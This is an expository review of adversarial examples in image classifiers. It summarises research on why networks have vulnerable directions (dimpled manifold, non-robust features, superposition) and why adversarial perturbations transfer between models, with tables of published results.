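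Successful attacks need checking too. In an earlier version of one study, a bug allowed perturbations ten times larger than the budget. The researchers corrected it by saving the finished images and measuring them with a separate program.

Small irregularities also make it harder to prove a minimum distance. Without the ripples, the earlier bound based on the steepest slope guarantees a distance of 0.05. With them, the steepest slope is 12 and the guaranteed distance falls to 0.008, even though the ripples move the boundary by at most 0.005.

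## Where do the vulnerable directions come from?

Local linearity explains how a small change can succeed in a direction where the network is steep, but not why the network is steep in that direction.

As earlier sections described, the steepness may come from overfitting that tilts the boundary or from random starting weights that training never changes. Other researchers have looked for a more general cause in the shape of the data, in useful but fragile patterns within it, or in how a network stores information.

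### A boundary that stays close to the data

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, assume that natural images lie near a low-dimensional data manifold. They illustrate this with a three-dimensional cube with all the images on a flat horizontal sheet halfway up, in red and blue clusters arranged like a chessboard. The network they trained on such data had a nearly horizontal boundary that followed the sheet, passing just below the red clusters and just above the blue ones, rather than the vertical walls we might expect between the colours.

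In their account, this happens in two phases. The boundary moves close to the sheet during the first few epochs ("clinging"), then slowly develops shallow bumps that put each cluster on the correct side ("dimpling").

We can see why this makes a network vulnerable by reducing the sheet to a line. Suppose that all images have z = 0, and that clusters of the two classes alternate at x = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The classifier

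s(x, z) = cos(πx) + 20z

gives every cluster a score of +1 or −1, with the correct sign. Its boundary is the wave z = −cos(πx)/20, which is never more than 0.05 from the line. An attacker who changes only x has to move an image by 0.5 to reach the boundary, but one who changes z needs only 0.05. The slope of 20 has no effect on natural images, because their z is always 0. Shamir and colleagues argue that training favours such a slope because it lets shallow bends fit the labels. With a slope of 1, the bends would have to be 20 times deeper.

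This would also explain why perturbations look like noise, since the shortest way across the boundary is roughly perpendicular to the direction toward images of the other class.

### Testing the model on real images

To estimate the manifold of real images, Shamir and colleagues trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. They ran PGD without restrictions, then only along the estimated manifold, and then only at right angles to it:

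| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions of input space | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Dimensions of estimated manifold | 16 | 128 | 3,584 |
| Distance along the manifold ÷ unrestricted distance | 3.6 | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| Distance at right angles ÷ unrestricted distance | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| The first ratio expected if the gradient had no preferred direction | 7.0 | 4.9 | 6.5 |

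Leaving the manifold made the attack much easier. Perturbations along the manifold were larger but made more sense to a person. For example, the part of one perturbation along the manifold began turning an 8 into a 2 by opening its loops.

The last row weakens this evidence, however. If a function is linear and its gradient is spread evenly over all n dimensions, restricting the attack to k of them multiplies the distance by √(n/k), because fewer dimensions are available. The measured ratio is somewhat higher than this for CIFAR-10, but slightly lower for ImageNet and only about half as high for MNIST. The dimpled manifold model needs the network to be especially steep at right angles to the manifold, and the figures show no such steepness for MNIST or ImageNet. Shamir and colleagues suggest that MNIST may be an exception because a linear classifier can classify it.

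The autoencoders also approximate the manifold only roughly. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between an image and its reconstruction was 7.9, about 26 times the distance to the nearest adversarial example PGD found. On ImageNet, the ratio was about 260. Near an image, the estimated manifold could therefore be oriented quite differently from the true one.

The evidence for clinging in real image data is also limited. When Shamir and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell over the first few epochs and then fluctuated. But the distance was already small before training, as we would expect from the theorems about random networks.

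Researchers disagree about whether adversarial examples leave the data manifold. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports that attacks restricted to an approximate manifold succeeded more often than attacks off it. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) describes an earlier experiment on artificial data with a known manifold, in which most adversarial examples left it. It also notes that it is very hard to tell whether a real image is on the manifold, and that defences that assume adversarial examples leave the manifold have a poor record.

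If the model is right, the vulnerable directions are broad. The network assigns a large region of inputs beyond the boundary to the other class, and the dimples are as wide as the clusters they surround. The model does not require the function to vary over distances shorter than the perturbation budget.

### Boundaries are close in useful directions

The shape of the data could also matter by determining which directions help to tell the classes apart. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020) by measuring the distance to the boundary in different directions.

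They first generated data with 100 dimensions, in which one direction separated the two classes and the other 99 contained only noise. In a trained network with ten hidden layers, the median distance to the boundary was 2.5 along the useful direction. The shortest route at right angles to it was 12.4, and a route using only three random noise directions was 102.

For real images, they grouped directions by frequency. Networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet had boundaries that were close to the images in low-frequency directions and far away in high-frequency ones. When they swapped the low and high frequencies in every training image and trained new networks, the distances largely swapped too. Where the boundary is close therefore depends on the data as well as the network's design.

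Networks trained on CIFAR-10 had decision boundaries at similar distances in directions of all frequencies. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the high frequencies from the training images, the boundary moved much further away in the high-frequency directions.

This is hard to reconcile with the dimpled manifold model. The filtered images did not vary in three quarters of the dimensions of input space, and the model predicts that the decision boundary is close to the images in those directions. One possible explanation is that convolutional networks reuse small filters that respond to many frequencies, so training on coarse patterns also changes the response to fine ones. A fully connected network has no such constraint and can keep its initial random weights in directions where the data does not vary.

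These measurements also suggest that the vulnerable directions are broad, since the same groups of directions were vulnerable for many test images. They don't show how close to linear the network's response was between each image and the decision boundary.

### Useful but fragile features

A direction can be useful for classification and still be easy to attack. Suppose an image has 1,000 numbers, each equal to 0.01 · y plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, where the label y is +1 or −1. Each number alone is a weak predictor of the label, but the sign of their average matches it about 99.9% of the time. Shifting every number by 0.02 against the label, a fifth of the noise's standard deviation, makes the sign wrong about 99.9% of the time.

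Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that real images contain many such patterns and that networks learn them because they improve accuracy. They define a feature as any function f from images to numbers, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature is useful if

average of y · f(x) > 0

and robustly useful if this remains true when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation for each image:

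average of [ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A "non-robust feature" in their sense passes the first test but fails the second. Ordinary training has no reason to avoid these features.

To test whether adversarial perturbations contain them, Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network and altered every training image so that this network assigned it to another class, t. They then changed the image's label to t. To a person, the resulting training set appears completely mislabelled, with pictures of dogs labelled as cats and so on. A new network saw only these images and labels during training, but the researchers tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels:

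| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Adversarial images, t chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Adversarial images, t determined by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. The new network had never seen a normal picture of a cat labeled "cat", so it must have learned something about cats from the perturbations.

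The last row provides the strongest evidence. With random labels, a perturbation can add a faint trace of an ordinary, robust feature, and a network might learn from that trace. When t depends on the original class, a network that relies on the visible content learns the wrong labels. If every dog is labeled "cat", for example, it will misclassify normal dogs. To get 43.7% right, the network had to rely on the perturbations despite the misleading visible content.

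One reply, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, suggested that the new network might be copying the old one ("distillation"). Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) answered in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the new one cannot be copying weights. It could be copying the features the old network uses, but this would give good accuracy on normal images only if those features were useful.

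In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that kept mainly the features an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on it produced a network with considerable robustness. This is further evidence that vulnerability depends partly on the data.

### Adversarial examples that carry no useful features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attacker can avoid useful features altogether. His attack tries to make one network, f, choose the wrong class t while ten other networks f₁, …, f₁₀ keep choosing the correct class y. It minimises

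L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

where L(f, x, t) is the loss of f on the image x with the label t. All the networks were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10. Nakkiran tried the examples on a newly trained network that had played no part in the attack, then used them to repeat the mislabelling experiment:

| Attack | Fools f | Fools the new network | Accuracy after training on the examples |
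|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, maximum norm | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's, maximum norm | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| PGD, Euclidean norm | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% |
| Nakkiran's, Euclidean norm | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

The new examples fooled f almost every time but hardly ever fooled another network. A network trained on them also learned nothing useful about the correct labels. The accuracies of 2.5% and 2.8% are below chance because the network learned to match the visible content to the wrong labels.

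Networks also have vulnerable directions that have little to do with useful patterns in the data. Nakkiran concludes that standard PGD finds features, but that "bugs are abundant as well". Engstrom and colleagues agree, and say they never claimed that features were the only cause, just that removing the bugs would not be enough to make networks robust. Nakkiran's attack needs an extra term to steer it away from the features that networks share, while ordinary attacks find those features without one.

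Accidental structure in this sense doesn't have to be fine-scale. Two networks with random weights can both be nearly linear over the distance of an attack and still have almost perpendicular gradients, so a perturbation made for one would rarely fool the other. Nakkiran's experiment shows that some vulnerability is specific to one network, but it doesn't measure how the network's function changes between the original input and the perturbed one.

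Nakkiran also built an example in which the data contain no fragile features. Each image is all black or all white, with a little noise added to each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel, where black is −1 and white is +1. But a ResNet-18 trained until it fitted 99.9% of the 10,000 training labels misclassified almost all test images after a change of 0.01 per pixel. It was still robust after one epoch, before it had fitted the wrong labels. The fully trained network resembles the overfitted linear classifiers of Tanay and Griffin.

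The irregularity in this example may be fairly coarse. Two noisy images of the same colour are typically about 4.5 apart in Euclidean distance, and the attack moves an image by at most 0.55. To fit their conflicting labels, the network's output has to change somewhere between them, but it doesn't need to fluctuate over distances shorter than the attack.

Ilyas and colleagues' definition puts no limit on how irregular a feature can be. Nakkiran considers it vacuous for a related reason. He argues that for any robust feature, one can construct a non-robust feature that has the same value on every natural image and differs only on other inputs. The experimental evidence is more specific and favours broad directions, because a second network can learn a pattern from thousands of separate perturbations and apply it to new images only if the pattern is fairly consistent across images.

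### Can the dimpled boundary explain the mislabelling experiment?

In Shamir and colleagues' model, the first network's boundary passes a short distance ε below the cat images and ε above the images of the other class. The attack moves each image by 2ε, so it ends up ε past the boundary. A second network trained on the moved images develops a boundary that follows them closely and bends by ε around them. This second boundary lies almost exactly where the first one was, so the second network classifies the original images correctly.

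This explanation works only if the second boundary follows the displaced images closely. A flat boundary along the original sheet would also separate the displaced images, at twice the distance, and every natural image would then lie on it.

The simple geometric picture also has no obvious way to distinguish Nakkiran's perturbations from those of PGD. Both move images just across the first network's boundary, but a network trained on Nakkiran's perturbed images did not learn to classify the originals. Nakkiran described the useful features as lying along the manifold and the network-specific part of the gradient as pointing off it, whereas Shamir and colleagues associate non-robust features with the off-manifold directions. Neither paper tested which description fits Nakkiran's examples.

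### Three features in two dimensions

The remaining explanation concerns how networks represent features internally. Many researchers think that a network represents a feature, such as the presence of wheels, as a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. When a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, these directions cannot all be perpendicular.

Suppose a layer with two neurons has to represent wheels, fur and feathers. It can place the three directions 120° apart:

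v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−½, √3/2), v₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

If the features are present in amounts a₁, a₂ and a₃, the layer's state is h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃. Later layers can estimate the amount of wheels from the dot product

v₁ · h = a₁ − ½a₂ − ½a₃

The last two terms are interference from fur and feathers. For an image with only wheels (a₁ = 1), the three estimates are 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU sets the negative estimates to zero, so the code works well as long as the features rarely occur together.

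An attacker can make them occur together. Suppose the network detects wheels when the estimate is above 0.5. If wheels had a neuron of their own, the attacker would have to lower a₁ by 0.5. With the shared code, the attacker can lower a₁ by 1/3 and raise a₂ and a₃ by 1/6 each, a change of length 0.41. The required change gets smaller as more features share the same dimensions. If M features are spread evenly over m dimensions, its length falls by a factor of √(M/m), which is about 2.2 for 100 features in 20 dimensions.

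*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed in a small network, and closely followed the number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis extended this experiment in 2025 with networks that compressed 100 features into 20 hidden units. The rarer each feature was, the more superposition the network used, and the easier it was to attack. The main exception was that vulnerability dipped when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, so it depends on how features are arranged as well as how many there are.

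### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) used a task in which the right answer is known even after an attack. Each input is a list of numbers, and each number is evidence for one class. The correct class is the one with the largest total. A linear network compresses the input into m dimensions and then computes one logit for each of the k classes. An attack counts as successful only if it changes the network's answer but not the correct class.

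The best perturbation for moving an input from class s to class t is proportional to

Wᵀ(w_t − w_s)

where W is the matrix that compresses the input, and w_t and w_s are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. The input numbers for an unrelated class change too if that class's direction overlaps with w_t − w_s. Perturbations found by PGD had an average cosine of 0.97 with this prediction for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10, and 0.92 for 90 in 30. Random directions had a cosine of about zero.

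This match is unsurprising, because the formula is the gradient of the difference between two logits, and in a linear network that gradient is the same at every input. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that the attack formula alone doesn't show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

Removing the superposition is a better test. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, Stevinson and colleagues found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts. Any change large enough to change the network's answer also changed the correct answer. Adding classes while keeping the number of dimensions fixed steadily lowered robustness.

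An independent replication in 2026 confirmed the main toy-model results. With two hidden dimensions, the share of inputs classified correctly under attack fell from 100% for two classes to 18.7% for eight. Without superposition, the PGD attack still matched the formula but failed to cross the boundary. The replication also found that classes whose evidence often appears together could collapse onto a shared direction when the hidden layer was narrow. Stevinson and colleagues had expected such classes to be arranged in a way that avoided interference.

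### Superposition in image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, networks that process an image as a set of patches, with a narrow layer just before the final one. For each successful attack, they measured how much the perturbation pushed on every class's logit. They compared this with the overlap between each class's direction in the final layer and the direction from the original class to the new one. They left out those two classes themselves, which would have inflated the correlation:

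| Dimensions of the narrow layer ÷ number of classes | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| STL-10 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

For instance, one perturbation meant to make a truck look like a car also lowered the logit for "horse" and raised the logit for "ship", as expected from the overlaps.

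Part of this correlation follows from the design. With only two dimensions before the final layer, all ten CIFAR-10 logits depend on the same two numbers, so any push from truck to car must move the other logits in a pattern set largely by their overlaps. The test reveals little about how the earlier layers turn a tiny change in the pixels into a large change in those two numbers. The narrowest layer also cut ordinary accuracy from 89.3% to 58.7%, though the researchers saw the same overlap trend in ResNet-50s that kept more of their accuracy.

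The correlation can also be high without a narrow layer. In transformers with 384 dimensions before the final layer, stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the images' variance from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues warn that regularisation may therefore create vulnerabilities. But the correlation describes the pattern of a successful attack, not how small the perturbation can be, and Tanay and Griffin found that weight decay made their small network harder to attack.

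Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary. The linear classifiers described earlier have adversarial examples without superposition, since a classifier with a single output has no overlapping features to exploit.

### What adversarial training changes inside a network

An earlier paper, Allen-Zhu and Li's *Feature Purification* (2020), also attributes the vulnerable directions to overlapping features. It assumes that each image combines a few patterns from a large dictionary. Under this assumption, it proves that ordinary training gives each neuron a small "dense mixture" of many patterns in addition to the ones it should detect.

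Suppose there are 1,000 perpendicular patterns of length 1, and each image contains ten of them. A neuron detects one pattern with weight 1 but also has a weight of 0.1 on each of the others. On a natural image containing that pattern, the nine other patterns have random signs and change the neuron's output by only about 0.3. An attacker can perturb the image along all 999 other patterns at once, which reduces the perturbation length needed to cancel the neuron's signal from 1 to about 0.3.

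In the theory, adversarial training removes these mixtures. In experiments on CIFAR-10, perturbations looked like dense noise before adversarial training and more like parts of real images afterwards. Microsoft Research notes in a summary of the work that natural images have a richer structure than the theory assumes.

Gorton and Lewis similarly found that adversarial training reduced superposition in their toy networks. They could not measure it directly in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, so they used sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a layer's outputs from a small number of learned features. The reconstructions were more accurate for more robust networks, which is indirect evidence that those networks had less superposition. The researchers had no way to change superposition in a real network and test whether its robustness changed too.

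Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects this result to fragile features. He trained toy networks on 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak features, so fewer features had to share the same space. The experiment's design made this outcome likely, because the perturbation budget, a tenth of the average input's length, was several times the highest value a weak feature could take.

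Other evidence goes against a simple link between superposition and vulnerability. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira et al., 2025) measured superposition as the number of effective features per neuron, estimated from the entropy of a layer's sparse-autoencoder activity. For example, a layer of 100 neurons in which 200 features shared the activity equally would have two effective features per neuron. Adversarial training sometimes increased superposition while making the network more robust. Superposition tended to rise when the task was simple and the network had capacity to spare, and to fall when the task was complex or the network small.

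Superposition mainly implies broad directions, because interference is a weighted sum that grows steadily as the attacker adds to it. ReLUs can complicate this because they block small amounts of interference but let larger amounts through, so the slope may change within the perturbation budget. In the last stage of Gorton and Lewis's ResNet-18, an unaltered image activated 126 sparse-autoencoder features on average, an FGSM example 128 and a PGD example 351. PGD is iterated, so it may have reached features with little influence on the gradient at the original image. But it is also the stronger attack, so the higher count doesn't by itself show that the gradient changed along the way.

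## Why does an adversarial example made on one model fool another?

Networks trained separately end up with different weights, yet an adversarial example made on one often fools another. Fragile patterns in the data and overlapping features could cause the networks to share some vulnerable directions. If the networks are also roughly linear over the distance of an attack, we can calculate how much of an attack on one carries over to another.

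### How much of a step carries over

Suppose an attacker takes one step of length ε along the surrogate's gradient. Let g_s be that gradient and g_t the target's gradient at the same image. The perturbation is δ = ε · g_s / ‖g_s‖. If the target's loss is nearly linear over this distance, it rises by

δ · g_t = ε · ‖g_t‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients, so cos θ is the gradient alignment. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived this formula and used it to study which attacks transfer.

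The length of the surrogate's gradient cancels out, so only its direction matters. A step of the same length along the target's own gradient would raise the loss by ε · ‖g_t‖. The alignment is therefore the fraction of that increase that a transferred step produces.

In 3,072 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about ±0.02. A cosine of 0.1 between a transferred step and the target model's gradient is well above chance, but the step must still be ten times as long as one along that gradient to have the same effect.

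How well an FGSM perturbation transfers depends on how many entries of the two models' gradients agree in sign. If 55% agree and all entries of the target's gradient have the same magnitude, the transferred perturbation has 10% of the effect of one made on the target itself.

Even weak alignment can be enough if the target model's boundary is close. If the boundary is flat and a distance D away, a transferred step of length ε crosses it when ε · cos θ is at least D, where cos θ is the step's alignment with the shortest direction to the boundary. The usual CIFAR-10 limit allows a perturbation of length 1.7. For one image tested by Ford and colleagues, the boundary was 0.12 away, so an alignment of 0.07 would be enough. At a distance of 1, the alignment would have to be about 0.6.

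Transfer can work better in one direction than in the other. Goodfellow and colleagues found that FGSM examples made on an ordinary maxout network caused an error rate of 19.6% on an adversarially trained one, while examples made on the adversarially trained network caused an error rate of 40.9% on the ordinary one. The angle between two models' gradients is the same in both directions, so under the first-order account such a difference comes mainly from the targets' margins and the sizes of their gradients.

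### Broad directions and private pockets

A perturbation can reach a broad region of error even if much of the perturbation points in other directions. Two networks are less likely to share small pockets of error. If the positions of these pockets depended on a network's random starting weights, the target's pockets would be in different places from the surrogate's, and a perturbation aimed at one of the surrogate's pockets would be little more likely to fool the target than random noise.

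A gradient can also be partly shared with other models and partly private to one model. Suppose each model's gradient has a shared part of length 1 and a private part of length 3, and that all these parts are perpendicular. The alignment between two models' gradients is then 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. Most of the attacker's step goes along the surrogate's private part, which has no effect on the target. Nakkiran's examples, which fooled one network almost every time and a new one about 1% of the time, are an extreme case of a private perturbation.

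### Do models make the same mistakes?

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that neural networks all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same training data. That classifier learns similar weights from different parts of the data, so the networks should share vulnerable directions and tend to choose the same wrong class.

To test this, they made adversarial examples on a deep maxout network for MNIST and gave them to two shallow models, a linear one (softmax regression) and a strongly curved one (an RBF network). Of all the examples that fooled the maxout network, softmax regression chose the same wrong digit as maxout on 54.6% and the RBF network did so on 16.0%. Much of this gap arose because the RBF network made fewer mistakes. Judging by the figures, softmax regression was wrong on about 65% of these examples and the RBF network on about 29%.

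The fairer comparison counts only examples that both models being compared got wrong. On these, softmax regression predicted the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time.

Two models picking at random among the nine wrong digits would agree 11% of the time. Any two reasonable classifiers should agree more often than that, because a damaged 4 looks more like a 9 than like a 0. The RBF network also agreed with softmax regression 53.6% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as a sign that the RBF network's behaviour is partly linear, but resemblance between digits could also explain it. The extra 30 points of agreement for softmax regression are better evidence for the linear view, though Goodfellow and colleagues did not claim that linearity explains every shared mistake.

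The ensemble of twelve maxout networks described earlier misclassified 87.9% of the examples made to attack a single member, even though the other eleven could have outvoted it. This was close to the 91.1% it misclassified when the examples were made to attack all twelve. This was an easy setting for transfer, because the members shared the same design and training data and the allowed perturbation was large.

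### Counting the shared directions

If vulnerable regions are broad, two models should share many directions of attack. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* describes a way to count these directions using mutually perpendicular perturbations, like those in the earlier search on Inception v3. The method arranges k perturbations evenly around the gradient, like the three edges that meet at a cube's corner around the cube's long diagonal. The cosine of the angle between each perturbation and the gradient is then 1/√k.

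For each image, the researchers tried several such arrangements on the surrogate and kept the one with the most successful perturbations. They then tried the same perturbations on a second network. All the networks classified MNIST digits, and each perturbation had a Euclidean length of at most 5:

| Type of network | Directions that fool the surrogate | Directions that also fool the target | Random mixtures that fool the surrogate | Random mixtures that fool the target |
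|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.3 | 24.9 | 99% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.2 | 2.2 | 80% | 63% |

The two fully connected networks shared about 25 directions per image, but the two convolutional networks shared about two. Mixtures of the directions still fooled the second convolutional network in 63% of attempts. A mixture can point closer to the gradient than any direction in it, just as the cube's diagonal lies between its edges.

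*Ensemble Adversarial Training* adapts the count of perpendicular perturbations to the maximum norm, using perturbations that change every pixel value by ε or −ε. Each of 50 perpendicular perturbations of this kind needs to match the sign of the gradient at only about 57% of the pixel values, so a perturbation can succeed while following the gradient only loosely.

The 2017 study also tested an attack that searched only within the linear region around each image. It found adversarial examples for 93% of the images on a fully connected surrogate, but only 17% of these fooled the second network, compared with 95% of those made with a single gradient step. The attack may have exploited details peculiar to the surrogate. Its examples may also have barely crossed the surrogate's boundary, because it required only that the wrong class score higher than the right one. In that case, a slightly different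 boundary would have been enough for the second network to classify them correctly.

### How far apart are two models' boundaries?

An attack that goes well past the surrogate's boundary will also cross the target's if the two boundaries are close together. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* measures the distance between the boundaries of logistic regression, an SVM and a neural network, on MNIST and on DREBIN, a collection of Android apps labelled as malicious or harmless. The researchers moved from each input in three directions and recorded where each model's answer changed. The directions were towards an adversarial example, towards the nearest input of another class, and towards a random point that the model put in another class.

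For most pairs of models, the gap between their boundaries was smaller than the distance from the input to the first boundary. This held in all three directions, so the models' boundaries were similar in general, not only in the direction of an attack. The main exception was attacks made on the SVM, where the gaps were much larger.

For two ordinary neural networks on MNIST, the average distance to the decision boundary in the adversarial direction was 1.64, and the gap between the two networks' boundaries was 0.32. When the target was adversarially trained, the gap grew to 0.63. A perturbation of about 2.3 would still cross both boundaries on a typical image, and the attack used perturbations more than twice that long, at 5.

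The researchers also tried a perturbation that does not depend on any model. They shifted images of 3s and 7s by a distance of 4 along the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, moving each image away from its own class. Accuracy fell from over 98% to 39% for a linear model, 51% for a quadratic one, 43% for a fully connected network and 76% for a convolutional network. At least one shared direction therefore comes directly from the data. The shift is more visible than a typical adversarial perturbation, and some of the shifted digits showed a faint trace of the other digit.

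### A task on which transfer fails

Two models can both be vulnerable without sharing their adversarial examples. The same researchers built such a case from the 3s and 7s. On the original digits, adversarial examples transferred between a linear and a quadratic model more than 60% of the time. They then altered two pixels in the centre of every image, giving them opposite signs in the 3s and the same sign in the 7s.

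The product of the two central pixels predicts the class perfectly, but neither pixel predicts it alone. A quadratic model can compute this product, while a linear model gains nothing from the two pixels. After both models were trained on these images, an ordinary gradient step still fooled the linear model, and changing the relative sign of the two pixels fooled the quadratic one. Neither perturbation transferred to the other model, and fooling both models required combining the two perturbations.

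The first-order formula explains this failure well. The quadratic model is steepest along two pixels that the linear model nearly ignores, so their gradients are nearly perpendicular. The example is artificial, but it shows that transfer depends on models learning similar things from the data, and that high accuracy does not guarantee that they do.

### Three factors that affect transfer

Demontis and colleagues identified three quantities that should affect transfer. The first two, the size of the target's gradient and the gradient alignment, come directly from the formula. The third is the variability of the surrogate's loss, which is how much the loss at a given input changes when the surrogate is retrained on a different sample of the same kind of data. A highly variable loss can have local peaks specific to one training run, and an attack that climbs such a peak may have little effect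 on another model.

They tested these ideas on the digits 8 and 9 from MNIST and on DREBIN. The models were linear and curved SVMs, logistic regression, ridge classifiers, small neural networks and random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. They trained a strongly and a weakly regularised version of each type. For the digits, they trained the target and the surrogate on separate sets of 5,900 images and repeated the whole experiment ten times.

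Within each type of model that could be attacked directly, the strongly regularised version had smaller gradients and was harder to fool. Gradient sizes are not directly comparable between types, because different types of model produce scores on different scales. For example, the weakly regularised logistic regression had the largest gradients of all but was not the most vulnerable model.

Gradient alignment correlated significantly with two measures of transfer. When alignment was higher, the perturbation made on the surrogate was more similar to the one made on the target itself, and the transferred attack caused a larger share of the error that a direct attack caused. The formula predicts this relationship, although most of the models tested were simple compared with modern networks.

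Adversarial examples transferred better on average from surrogates with a less variable loss, and within each type these were the strongly regularised ones. They worked nearly as well when trained on only a fifth of the surrogate data. This third factor, the variability of the loss, has no counterpart in a purely linear account, because a linear loss has no local peaks where an attack can get stuck.

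### Why a chosen wrong class transfers less well

The attacks so far were untargeted, meaning that any wrong answer counted as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses which wrong class the model should output. Targeted attacks are much harder to transfer, because the chosen class has to score higher than every other class on the second model.

For example, suppose the target's logits for a photograph are 10 for "dog", 9 for "wolf" and 2 for "bus", and the attacker wants it classified as "bus". The perturbation achieves this on the surrogate, but only part of its effect carries over to the target, where it lowers the "dog" logit by 2 and raises the "bus" logit by 2. The target's logits are now 8, 9 and 4, so it classifies the photograph as "wolf", which counts as a success for an untargeted attack but not for a targeted one.

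Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, measured the difference on five ImageNet networks: three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They used 100 photographs that all five classified correctly and chose target classes with meanings far from the true ones. The table gives the range of results on networks that had played no part in making the examples. The size is the root mean square change per pixel value, in brightness steps out of 255:

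| Perturbation | Size | Any wrong class | The chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 24 | 14–33% | 0% |
| Untargeted, one surrogate | 1.2–1.6 | 0–16% | – |
| Untargeted, one surrogate | 23–24 | 61–95% | – |
| Untargeted, four surrogates | 17–18 | 94–100% | – |
| Targeted, one surrogate | 23–24 | not given | 0–4% |
| Targeted, four surrogates | 30–31 | not given | 11–46% |

Perturbations of one or two brightness steps always fooled the surrogate but rarely transferred. Transfer became common only when the perturbations were so large that random noise of the same size also caused some errors. The targeted attacks always succeeded on the surrogate used to make them, but almost never on another network.

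Liu and colleagues offered a geometric explanation based on a flat slice through input space containing VGG-16's gradient at one image and a random direction. Within this slice, each of the five networks predicted only 9 to 21 of the 1,000 possible classes. An attacker who moves along a single gradient can therefore reach few classes. Targeted one-step attacks reached the chosen class on only about 1% of images, even on the network used to make them.

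Attacking four networks at once raised targeted transfer to between 11% and 46%. Targeted examples of about the same size made on one surrogate reached the chosen class at most 5% of the time, so the larger size of the four-network perturbations does not explain the increase. In the earlier example with shared and private parts, averaging the gradients of four surrogates halves the private part and raises the alignment with a fifth model from 0.10 to 0.18. Adding more surrogates could raise the alignment to at most 0.32, because the fifth model's gradient has a private part too.

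Liu and colleagues also sent their targeted examples to Clarifai.com, a commercial image classifier with its own training data and labels. They judged that 76% of the examples made on four networks received labels irrelevant to the true content, and 18% received labels close to the intended one. For examples made on VGG-16 alone, the figures were 57% and 2%.

### Transfer to transformers and vision-language models

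Later attacks have greatly narrowed the gap between architectures. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared more than a hundred transfer attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-style images, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Most tests used a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, as the surrogate, and the targets included vision transformers.

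A common iterated attack with momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next, fooled VGG-16 on 57.9% of the pictures but two transformers, Swin and ViT, on only 28.1% and 14.5%. Making the examples on four convolutional networks at once raised the rates for the transformers to 65.3% and 32.2%. The strongest attack in the comparison used only the ResNet-50, with random variations of the input and the model, and fooled Swin on 96.3% and ViT on 90.6%. Two architectures can therefore share many weaknesses even when a basic attack transfers poorly between them.

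The gap between untargeted and targeted transfer has also become smaller, but it depends heavily on the target. One attack, L2T, learns which combination of image transformations to apply at each step. From a ResNet-50, it gave these success rates:

| Target | Any wrong class | The chosen class |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 95.1% | 80.5% |
| Inception v3 | 90.7% | 79.4% |
| Swin | 86.4% | 84.3% |
| ViT | 63.2% | 41.5% |
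| Adversarially trained network | 48.6% | 0.2% |

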